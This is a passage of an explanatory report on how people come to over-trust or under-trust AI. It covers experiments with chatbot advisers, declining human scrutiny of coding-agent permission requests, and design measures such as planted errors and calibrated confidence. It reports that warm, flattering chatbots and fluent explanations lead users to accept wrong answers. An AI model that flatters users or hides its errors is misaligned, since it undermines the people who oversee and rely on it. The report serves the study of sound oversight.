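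An experiment in which the AI fails often may show how people behave once they know it is unreliable, and make them look much more vigilant than they would be when an AI first starts to fail. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI coding agents, supports this. Participants caught hidden defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but the effect was weaker once the agent had done a task correctly in between.

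The medical studies fit the same pattern only loosely. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's wrong answer 50% of the time when it was wrong in 52% of cases, 57% when it was wrong in 36%, and 78% when it was wrong in 2.3%. But the tasks and clinicians also differed between studies, and the clinicians would have made many of these mistakes anyway. A better test would let the same people use an accurate AI long enough to form a realistic opinion of it, then make it worse without warning them. The mammogram study came closest, but it gave participants only ten correct suggestions to judge the AI by, far fewer than they would see in months of use.

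Results from ordinary use, by contrast, can understate the harm that AI errors could do. The lung pathology AI mostly failed on cases that the pathologists also got wrong, so few correct diagnoses were at risk from its errors. A faulty update or a new scanner could cause errors on easy cases instead, and the rate of harm could then be higher than the low rate in the trial.

Organisations also can't rely on user complaints to detect failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with AI systems and found that in 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the AI's responses with those of three newer models, they found far fewer failures, but most were still of this kind. A user who says nothing may still have noticed the error and discarded the answer, so the 79% doesn't measure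 over-reliance.

Checking a random sample works better. In the 1,000-case example, suppose someone checks 50 high-confidence answers and catches 60% of the errors among them. She would find between one and two errors on average while the AI was working, and nine once it had failed.

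## Tracking how reliance changes with use

A user's reliance on AI can rise for different reasons that look the same in a log of their decisions. Suppose an examiner accepts 60% of the AI's recommendations in January and 90% in June. She may have seen the AI do well and raised her estimate of how often it is right, so more recommendations now pass the same reliance threshold. Or she may have grown tired of opening files and lowered the threshold.

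Models of a single decision take her belief in the AI as given, but over many decisions that belief depends on what she has seen the AI do. A simple rule for updating it is

new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and trust is her estimate of the chance that the AI's next output is right. If her trust is 0.85 and the AI fails, it drops to 0.765.

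A user with a threshold of 0.8 now stops relying on the AI. One success would raise her trust to 0.789 and a second to 0.810, so she must see two successes before relying on it again. A user with a threshold of 0.7 keeps relying on it after the first failure and stops only if the next output is also wrong, which would lower her trust to 0.689. The same error changed only the first user's behaviour, though neither user's threshold has changed.

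The first user starts relying on the AI again only if she sees those two successes. She will see them if she keeps checking the AI's outputs, but if she goes back to deciding claims alone without opening the recommendations, her trust stays at 0.765 however good the AI is. Even an AI that is right 90% of the time will eventually fail twice in a row, which lowers a user's trust from 0.9 to 0.729 and can permanently end her use of it.

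Too much trust can also last, because users who accept outputs without checking miss most of the failures. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and its user hears about only a third of its errors and counts everything else as a success. She counts 90% of its outputs as successes, so her trust settles at around 0.9.

### Learning with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to test how much people learn from an AI's record when they see the outcomes and when they don't. The students who kept giving in to an always-wrong chatbot were in the first experiment. In all four, people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four of these discussions, the adviser was always right (helpful), right half the time (mixed) or always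 wrong (unhelpful). In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how many people ended up agreeing with it on that fifth question.

| Experiment | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: chatbot, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: chatbot, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: chatbot, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
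| 4: chatbot, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed the chatbot less if it had been wrong before. The 128 students in the second experiment never saw the correct answers, and the chatbot's earlier mistakes didn't affect how much they followed it.

The third experiment randomly assigned whether each of 420 students got feedback. To make students less likely to give up the right answer on the last question, it used the question each had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who switched therefore gave up a right answer they had felt almost certain of, after seeing the chatbot be right four times, so its good record made its one error more harmful. Without feedback, the unhelpful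 chatbot did slightly better than the helpful one, but that difference could easily be chance.

Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a helpful source and 6% from an unhelpful one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can apparently learn from a bare hint's track record much as they do from a chatbot's. Conversation also makes the advice more persuasive.

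People without feedback resisted some of the errors. When the chatbot argued against their answer in the first four conversations of the third experiment, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if that answer was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. But resisting a wrong claim did not make them more sceptical of the chatbot later, so in terms of the updating rule, they did not record the rejected output as a failure.

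The fourth experiment compared the chatbot with human advisers, using 263 adults recruited online. Across all five questions, people ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before it had any record, they ended up agreeing with the chatbot 83% of the time and with the human advisers 50% of the time. A perfect record increased agreement with the chatbot but made no clear difference for the human advisers. However, the human advisers were other participants rather than experts. They had to argue for whatever answer the researchers gave them, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's.

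Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in the chatbots started high, did not grow, and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The high start is clear, but their figures suggest that confirmed successes also add some trust. In the third experiment, the helpful chatbot changed far more minds with feedback than without it. In an exploratory comparison in the fourth, its success rate was 74% with no track record and 90% after four right answers.

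Since the experimenters varied the record and the feedback, the simplest explanation for these differences is that trust changed while thresholds stayed the same. The experiments covered only five short conversations in one sitting, with no bonus for being right, so they can't show how months of use affect trust or thresholds.

### When users copy each other

Users also learn from colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* explores this by simulating 400 users who each face 100 tasks. For each task, a user can work alone, accept the AI's answer or check it, and she tends to choose whichever option seems best given her trust in the AI. She learns how good the answer was if she checks it, but gets only a weaker signal, biased towards optimism, if she accepts it unchecked. Because the users are simulated, the results show what follows from these assumptions, not how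 common overreliance is among real people.

The simulation gives each decision an over-reliance score of 1 if the user accepts a wrong answer without checking it, 0.5 if they do the same with a partly right answer, and 0 otherwise. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the average over all decisions was about 0.30.

Letting users learn from their neighbours' experiences made their trust more alike but left over-reliance at 0.30 to 0.31, because averaging evens out trust without changing its mean. For example, if three users with trust of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all adopt the group average, they each end up at 0.7 and the average stays the same. The result can change if users share opinions instead of experiences and the best-connected users have unusual levels of trust. When those users started out distrustful, over-reliance fell from 0.299 to 0.272.

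Seeing other people accept answers unchecked had a much larger effect. The simulation adds *s* × *π* to the value of accepting, where *π* is the share of a user's neighbours who accepted unchecked on the previous task and *s* is the strength of their example. With this term, over-reliance rose from 0.30 to 0.51, and the share of tasks on which users checked the answer fell from 29% to 0.4%. The term lowers the threshold for accepting. If *s* is 0.3 and all her neighbours accepted unchecked, a user needs 0.3 less trust to accept an answer rather than solve the task alone.

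A simplified version shows when such a group could tip suddenly from one state to another. Everyone is alike and chooses between accepting unchecked and being careful. The share who accept unchecked, *u*, settles where

*u* = 1/(1 + exp(−*θ*(*su* − *c*))).

Here *c* is the advantage of being careful when nobody else accepts AI output unchecked, and *θ* is how consistently people choose the better option. Two stable outcomes are possible only if *θs* is above 4 and *c* is within a limited range. With *θ* = 10 and *s* = 0.6, that range is about 0.26 to 0.34. If *c* is 0.3, the group can settle at either 7% or 93% unchecked use, depending on where it starts.

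Such a group would show hysteresis, meaning that a change can persist after its cause is reversed. If *c* dropped from 0.3 to 0.2, the group would move to the high level of unchecked use. It would stay there when *c* returned to 0.3, and would go back to the lower level only once *c* passed 0.34.

The full simulation showed no hysteresis, even though *θs* reached 6. Groups that started with low or high trust reached the same state at every value of *s*. The paper attributes this to differences between users, chance, and changes in the advantage of being careful as trust and tasks change, which together smooth out the jump. In a real workplace, checking might then fade gradually, which is harder to notice than a sudden collapse.

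The paper also tested three remedies with *s* at 0.3, where over-reliance was 0.49 and users checked only 4% of the time. Letting users see when others checked, so that they copied checking too, raised checking to 100% and cut over-reliance to zero. Weakening the influence of unchecked use by 40% raised checking to 17% and cut over-reliance to 0.39. Reducing the effort of checking by three quarters raised checking only to 12%. But the simulation favored the first remedy by setting the influence of users who checked at more than three times that of users who didn't. When the influence of users who checked was set lower, the remedy worked only partly. The simulation is therefore a reason to try making checks visible, but it doesn't show that this works better than making checks easier.

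### Approvals of coding agents

The best field data on how reliance changes with use come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, which leaves a record of approvals.

Anthropic studied users of its own agent, Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

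Part of the increase may not reflect growing trust. In text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it well before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data.

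Users who see permission requests approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably safe, and the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6% of testers blocked. The block rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click through fastest may also reach the most requests. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check.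 Still, the 17% early block rate suggests that many testers paid little attention from the beginning.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers over seven months, covering 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their own reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change.

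Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The submissions did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, a loss of attention through repetition. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more code but inspect it just as closely.

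That argument is weak. Checking is less useful when the AI is more likely to be right, so a reviewer with a fixed threshold should inspect less as her trust grows. Better code would also give her less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the code improved. Their data show that reliance rose but do not establish whether it rose too far.

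In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that 33.6% of 107 software practitioners surveyed said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One complained of having to click something every ten seconds, and the researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Fatigue lowers the threshold without any change in trust. In the earlier example, where a wrong decision means a loss of 100 and checks catch 80% of errors, the best threshold falls from 0.975 to 0.925 if a check feels like a loss of 6 instead of 2. But 57.0% also said they were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker, so fatigue and trust probably both play a part.

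Knowing about failures doesn't seem to be enough to keep users careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Because they surveyed developers only once, the results can't show that hearing about problems makes anyone less careful. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some of its actions without close review.

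### What to log

To find out why reliance has changed, an organisation needs the user's beliefs and the AI's actual accuracy as well as a record of approvals. Asking for a belief rating on every output would annoy people, so it is better to ask on a small random sample, before the user decides. Someone else should then audit a random sample of outputs to find out how many were right. Together these separate four situations that call for different responses:

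| What has happened | User's stated belief | Acceptance at the same belief | AI's audited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI improved and the user noticed | Higher | Same | Higher |
| The user's trust outgrew the AI | Higher | Same | Same |
| The user's threshold fell | Same | Higher | Same |
| The AI got worse and the user didn't notice | Same | Same | Lower |

The first needs no correction. The second and fourth call for showing the user the AI's current error rate. The third calls for changing the stakes, the workload or the design of the tool.

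The audit should include recommendations that the user never opened. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the AI has been right ever since the user gave up on it after two bad errors.

The log should also distinguish between accepting an output, checking it and deciding alone, and record who or what did the checking. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes an engineer at a financial technology startup who had an AI agent read the code, checked the agent's findings, and then made the final decision. The platform recorded only the approval, so its log would not show if reviewers started to hand more of the reading to an agent. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

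*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests several signs that users are paying less attention. Users may review output faster while approving it at the same rate, disagree with the AI less often, or stop asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. They could also do any of these because the AI has improved and they trust it more, so the signs are reasons to investigate rather than proof of a problem.

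Planted errors are more informative because they show directly whether users still catch mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them, but to have an 80% chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 70% to 50%, a manager needs about 90 planted errors before the change and 90 after it. If ten examiners each handle 60 claims a day and 1% of the recommendations contain a planted error, collecting 90 takes 15 working days. For a single examiner it would take 150, so planted errors are better for spotting drift in a department than in one person. Someone also has to correct the planted errors that examiners miss before the insurer pays those claims.

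Every log should record changes to the AI, its settings and the mix of cases. On 14 August 2026, for example, Anthropic began making an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, so new sessions no longer ask the user to approve each action. Approval rates from before and after that date measure different things, so a chart that joins them could suggest a sharp change in users' behaviour when only the default changed.

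Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use to judge performance, and that people may change how they work to improve their results on the measure. An examiner who knows that her manager tracks review times can leave a file open while she does something else. She can't fake catching a planted error, but she may look for planted errors instead of reading the claim.

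## Changing reliance through design

An organisation that wants people to rely on an AI differently can try to change their reliance threshold, their belief about the AI, their self-confidence, the effort of checking, or their ability to tell correct output from incorrect output. The table shows how each change should affect the two kinds of error.

| What the measure does | Example | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
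|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the threshold | A forced pause before accepting | Falls | Rises |
| Lowers belief in the AI | A warning that the AI is overconfident | Falls | Rises |
| Raises self-confidence | Telling users how well they do alone | Falls | Rises |
| Makes checking cheaper | Showing the invoice beside the recommendation | Falls | Changes little |
| Improves discrimination | Stated confidence that is high mainly when the AI is right | Falls | Falls |

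The first three make users warier of every output, which can do more harm than good. Suppose a warning lowers the share of wrong recommendations that an examiner accepts from 50% to 30%, and the share of right ones from 80% to 60%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, then in every hundred recommendations she rejects two more wrong ones and 18 more right ones. Suppose also that she decides those cases alone and is right 90% of the time, and that, as before, a wrong decision costs 100 and solving a case costs 5. Deciding a case alone then costs 15 on average, so each wrong recommendation she rejects saves 85 and each right one she rejects adds 15. In total, the warning saves 170 and adds 270. It would reduce total costs only if the AI were wrong more than 15% of the time, but a researcher who measured only over-reliance would see the fall from 50% to 30% and conclude that the warning had worked.

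### Making users stop before they accept

Cognitive forcing interrupts users so that they think about a case before accepting the AI's answer. For example, they may have to give their own answer first, or wait before they can click "accept". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI advice.

Later work is less encouraging about under-reliance. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, summarise cognitive forcing as reducing over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate, which we would expect if it mainly raises the threshold. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the rearrest predictions fits this, since answering first did not make people better at choosing which of the AI's answers to accept.

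One way to limit the harm is to interrupt only those users who are likely to accept too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, did this by adapting an assistant to the user's current trust. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. The user answers a question alone.
2. She sees the AI's answer and stated confidence, and gives a final answer.
3. She learns the right answer and rates her trust in the AI from 0 to 10.
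4. If her rating is 4 or lower, the assistant adds a few sentences supporting its answer to the next question. If her rating is above 8, it adds one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Otherwise it adds nothing.
5. She rates her trust again after that question, and the cycle continues for 30 questions.

The participants were members of the public answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing artificial cases. Without adaptation, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that contradicted their own when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the correct ones when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

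Giving users supporting explanations when their trust was low reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. Giving them counter-explanations when their trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. In both cases the sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates also fell, so reducing one did not increase the other by as much.

These experiments used a simulated AI. Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the science task with a small language model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group:

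| When trust was low or high | Ordinary assistant | Adaptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Over-reliance plus under-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Right final answers | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice equals 100% minus the combined error rate. It grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, which suggests that people were better able to tell right advice from wrong.

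The explanations worked less well when doctors saw them on every question. Supporting explanations then lowered the doctors' accuracy, and counter-explanations helped less than when they were shown only occasionally.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested a pure form of cognitive forcing on the science questions. When trust was above 8, users had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could respond. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, a ten-second message before the answer saying the AI was "thinking" did not reduce under-reliance. Even if an examiner had to wait ten seconds on all sixty of their daily claims, the waits would take only as long as one ten-minute check.

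The explanations can change later trust ratings, which weakens the comparison at low and high trust. The low-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of people or follow different experiences. Users who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the extra time may explain some of the benefit.

Using the method in a workplace would be harder, because it needs a trust rating and the right answer after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the AI's recent record and other features of the session, but their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust users reported, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

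The fixed cut-offs are also questionable, because a user who rates an AI 9 out of 10 may be right if it is far more accurate than she is. It would be better to intervene when her stated belief about the AI's accuracy differs from its audited accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest something similar for future work.

### Displaying the AI's confidence

An AI's stated confidence affects how much users believe each output, so a misleading number can cause either kind of error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to recognise photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They answered first, then saw an AI's answer and confidence. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for a third.

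The overconfident AI raised the misuse rate, the researchers' measure of switching to wrong advice, from 28% with the calibrated AI to 41%. People improved on their first answers by 7.2 percentage points with the overconfident AI, compared with 11.9 with the calibrated one. The underconfident AI raised the disuse rate from 73% to 83% and reduced the improvement to 6.5 points. Only 26% of the people using the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident.

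The disuse rates look alarming because they include cases where the person had already given the right answer and didn't need to switch. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so they needed help in roughly 35% of the cases the AI got right. With the calibrated AI, they switched to the right answer in 27% of the cases it got right, so they rejected about a quarter of the right advice they needed. With the underconfident AI, they rejected about half.

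In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tried to correct people's beliefs by telling them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and by giving them feedback on ten practice photographs. Now 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Misuse fell from 41% in the first experiment to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. By the same rough calculation, the share of correct advice that people needed but rejected rose from a quarter to more than 40%. Their final accuracy did not clearly improve.

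People who received this training trusted the AI's answers less, although those answers were as accurate as before. The explanation of overconfidence may have contributed, because its example was an AI with 90% confidence but 70% accuracy, which is twice the actual gap. A warning that gave the AI's actual accuracy and average confidence might have caused less under-reliance, but the experiment did not test one.

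The better remedy is for the developer to correct the displayed numbers. But calibration alone is not enough, because an AI that displays its average accuracy beside every answer is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users choose between answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* tested what happens when an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. It measures this separation by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC is 0.5 if confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the experiment, 110 people judged which of four colours was most common among moving dots, with help from one of five simulated AIs. Before seeing the AI's advice, they were right about 55% of the time.

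The paper's mathematical model predicts how well an ideal user would do. If she is right on a share *h* of cases and the AI on a share *a*, their joint reliability is

*h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)],

where *r* = (logit *h* − logit *a*)/*d* − *d*/2. Here *d* is the distance between the AI's typical confidence in right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, logit means log-odds, and Φ is the share of a standard normal curve below a given value. The ideal user turns down a share Φ(*r*) of the AI's right answers and a share Φ(*r* + *d*) of its wrong ones. The last column of the table uses this formula with *h* = 0.55.

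| AI accuracy | AUC | People's final accuracy | Ideal user's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% | 77% |

People's accuracy rose from 67% to 78% when they could better tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, even though the answers themselves were no better. The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped as much as the best of the more accurate ones, because people could tell when to ignore it.

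The experiment measured final accuracy and did not report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, but the formula implies that both should fall as AUC rises. If the AI is 66% accurate and the AUC is 0.76, the ideal user accepts 49% of its wrong answers and rejects 17% of its right ones. With an AUC of 0.99, those rates fall to 7% and 4%. Real users may gain less, because the participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant.

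### Influencing the user's self-confidence

The confidence an AI displays can also change users' confidence in their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI whose stated confidence averaged 80%, and another 40 alone. Their average self-confidence moved towards the AI's during the second stage and stayed closer to it in the third. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right weakened the effect.

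The AI was right 80% of the time, so its confidence was justified, but the participants were right only 64% of the time. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence made them more overconfident. Before they used the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident. That link was absent during and after its use.

Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence under-relied on it more (a correlation of 0.34) and over-relied on it less (−0.23), as one would expect if most of them were overconfident. Other differences between the participants could explain these correlations. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's answers without its confidence, so some of the drift could come from working with an AI rather than from the displayed numbers.

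This complicates showing users the AI's confidence. An examiner who sees "80%" all day may become more confident in the AI, but she may also become more confident in herself. If she decides whether to rely on the AI by comparing the two, her reliance would then change less than the designer intended.

People who are surer of their own answers adopt fewer of the AI's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, adoption fell from 81.8% at the lowest self-confidence to 35.9% at the highest. Each step up the five-point self-confidence scale reduced the odds of adoption by about 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right.

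In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose using this link by raising or lowering users' self-confidence. They asked 121 people to predict whether share prices would rise or fall, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The table shows how often people accepted AI predictions that contradicted their own.

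| Self-confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Low | 41.2% | 43.2% |

Takayanagi and colleagues calculate that lowering users' self-confidence when the AI is right would raise acceptance by 47.6% (13 percentage points), and that raising it when the AI is wrong would cut acceptance by 51.6% (22 percentage points). The 47.6% and 51.6% are relative changes in acceptance rates, not gains in accuracy, although the researchers describe them as potential gains in team performance of nearly 50%.

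The projection also assumes perfect control over people's self-confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. A system would have to know which predictions were wrong, and if it knew that, it could correct them. Otherwise, it could only raise or lower self-confidence for all predictions alike. Lowering it would make people accept more right advice, but would increase their acceptance of wrong advice by more. With these acceptance rates, that would improve accuracy only if the AI were right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

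The experiment compared acceptance rates for predictions that people happened to feel sure or unsure about, but it didn't change anyone's self-confidence and measure the effect on reliance. The predictions people felt unsure about may also have been harder. Takayanagi and colleagues showed that simple models could tell high self-confidence from low about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and that people felt surer after reading company news in a positive or negative tone than in a neutral one. But rewriting the news to adjust an investor's self-confidence would be risky, because a more positive tone could also change which way she expects the price to move.

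### Making errors easier to find

Helping users recognise wrong answers can reduce both kinds of error, but the right kind of help seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the April 2026 study that measured adoption at different levels of self-confidence, also compared several ways of presenting AI advice. In one experiment, 80 students answered ten verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI got six right, so a student who accepted all its answers would have scored 60%.

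| What students saw | Agreed when AI was right | Found right answer when AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations improved both rates and gave the only result above 60%, but students still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

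The same approach did not work on visual puzzles, in which another 100 students looked for the missing panel in a grid of shapes. With the AI's explanations, students agreed with 84.2% of its right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities for each option, they agreed with 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance, and no form of support clearly improved accuracy over the AI's answer alone. In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, adding an explanation after the AI's answer made students more confident but no more accurate.

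One possible reason is that written explanations suit verbal arguments better than patterns of shapes. Another is that the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong LSAT answers, which would have made its probabilities a poor guide. The two experiments also used different AI models, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the task. An organisation should therefore test explanations on its own work before adopting them.

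Zhu and colleagues propose a measure called error verifiability, which tests whether an AI's explanations expose its errors. A rater judges whether each answer is right, once from the answer alone and once with the explanation. The researchers sort the cases into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the explanation. They calculate the share of cases in each group that the rater judged correctly with the explanation, then average the four shares. A rater who accepts every answer gets 100% in the two groups with right answers and 0% in the other two, for a score of 0.5, however accurate the AI is.

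Across five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training a model on people's preferences between answers could also make errors harder to find. Such training lowered one model's score from 0.72 to 0.60 on wrong answers that raters had already misjudged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes explanations of wrong answers more fluent, which removes clues that the answers are wrong.

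Two methods of rewriting explanations helped, and both added new information. For mathematics, the system compared an answer with its other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the explanation to highlight inconsistencies. For factual questions, it rewrote the explanation using an external fact-check. Rewriting explanations in a different style did not help, nor did adding words that accurately expressed the AI's confidence.

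These results come from AI raters standing in for people. In a check with 19 students, the AI raters agreed only moderately with the students, who judged slightly fewer answers correctly with explanations (80.9%) than without (83.6%). The rewritten explanations are worth testing with real users, but their effect on over-reliance and under-reliance at work is unknown.

An assistant's manner can also affect whether users accept its errors. In *The Decision to Verify*, a May 2026 study, 199 people answered six factual questions with either a neutral or a warm chatbot, each of which was wrong half the time. The warm version gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. Friendliness doesn't indicate whether an answer is right,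 so designers can tone it down without removing anything that helps users judge. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, versus 5.7 for the warm one, so a colder baseline might show a larger difference.

Every question page also had a web search button, which made checking easy. But whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots and little on the particular answer. Some checked every answer, while others trusted the chatbot by default. A button like this may save time for people who already check, but not persuade those who never do to start. More web searching did not predict higher accuracy, although consulting other AI sources did. The researchers had chosen questions with conflicting or misleading search results, so searching may help more with ordinary questions.

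### Judging whether a measure worked

A test of a design change needs both right and wrong outputs, and it should report how many wrong ones users accepted, how many right ones they rejected, and how long they took. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 50% to 35% requires about 170 wrong outputs with the change and 170 without it, and more if each user judges many of them.

The wrong outputs in a test should include failures that users have not seen before, because a test with only familiar errors can miss a weakness in how users rely on the AI. Suppose an ideal user has learned to follow an AI that is 66% accurate and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.99. A fault then makes the AI as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, while its accuracy stays the same. If she doesn't notice, she goes from accepting 7% of its wrong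 answers to accepting 96%, and her final accuracy falls from 82% to 66%.

Nearly all the evidence on these measures comes from single sessions, often about half an hour long. That is too short to show whether users will still read a counter-explanation after seeing hundreds of them. They may not, since results were weaker when people saw explanations on every question, and Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands after many permission requests.

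An insurer could test whether examiners get used to a measure against over-reliance by randomly giving it to half of them for two months. It would plant the same kinds of errors in both groups' claims in the first and last weeks, and add a new kind in the last week. If the gap in over-reliance between the groups shrank by the last week, the examiners probably got used to the measure. The insurer should also have both groups decide some claims without the AI at the end, because changes in self-confidence can persist after the AI is removed.
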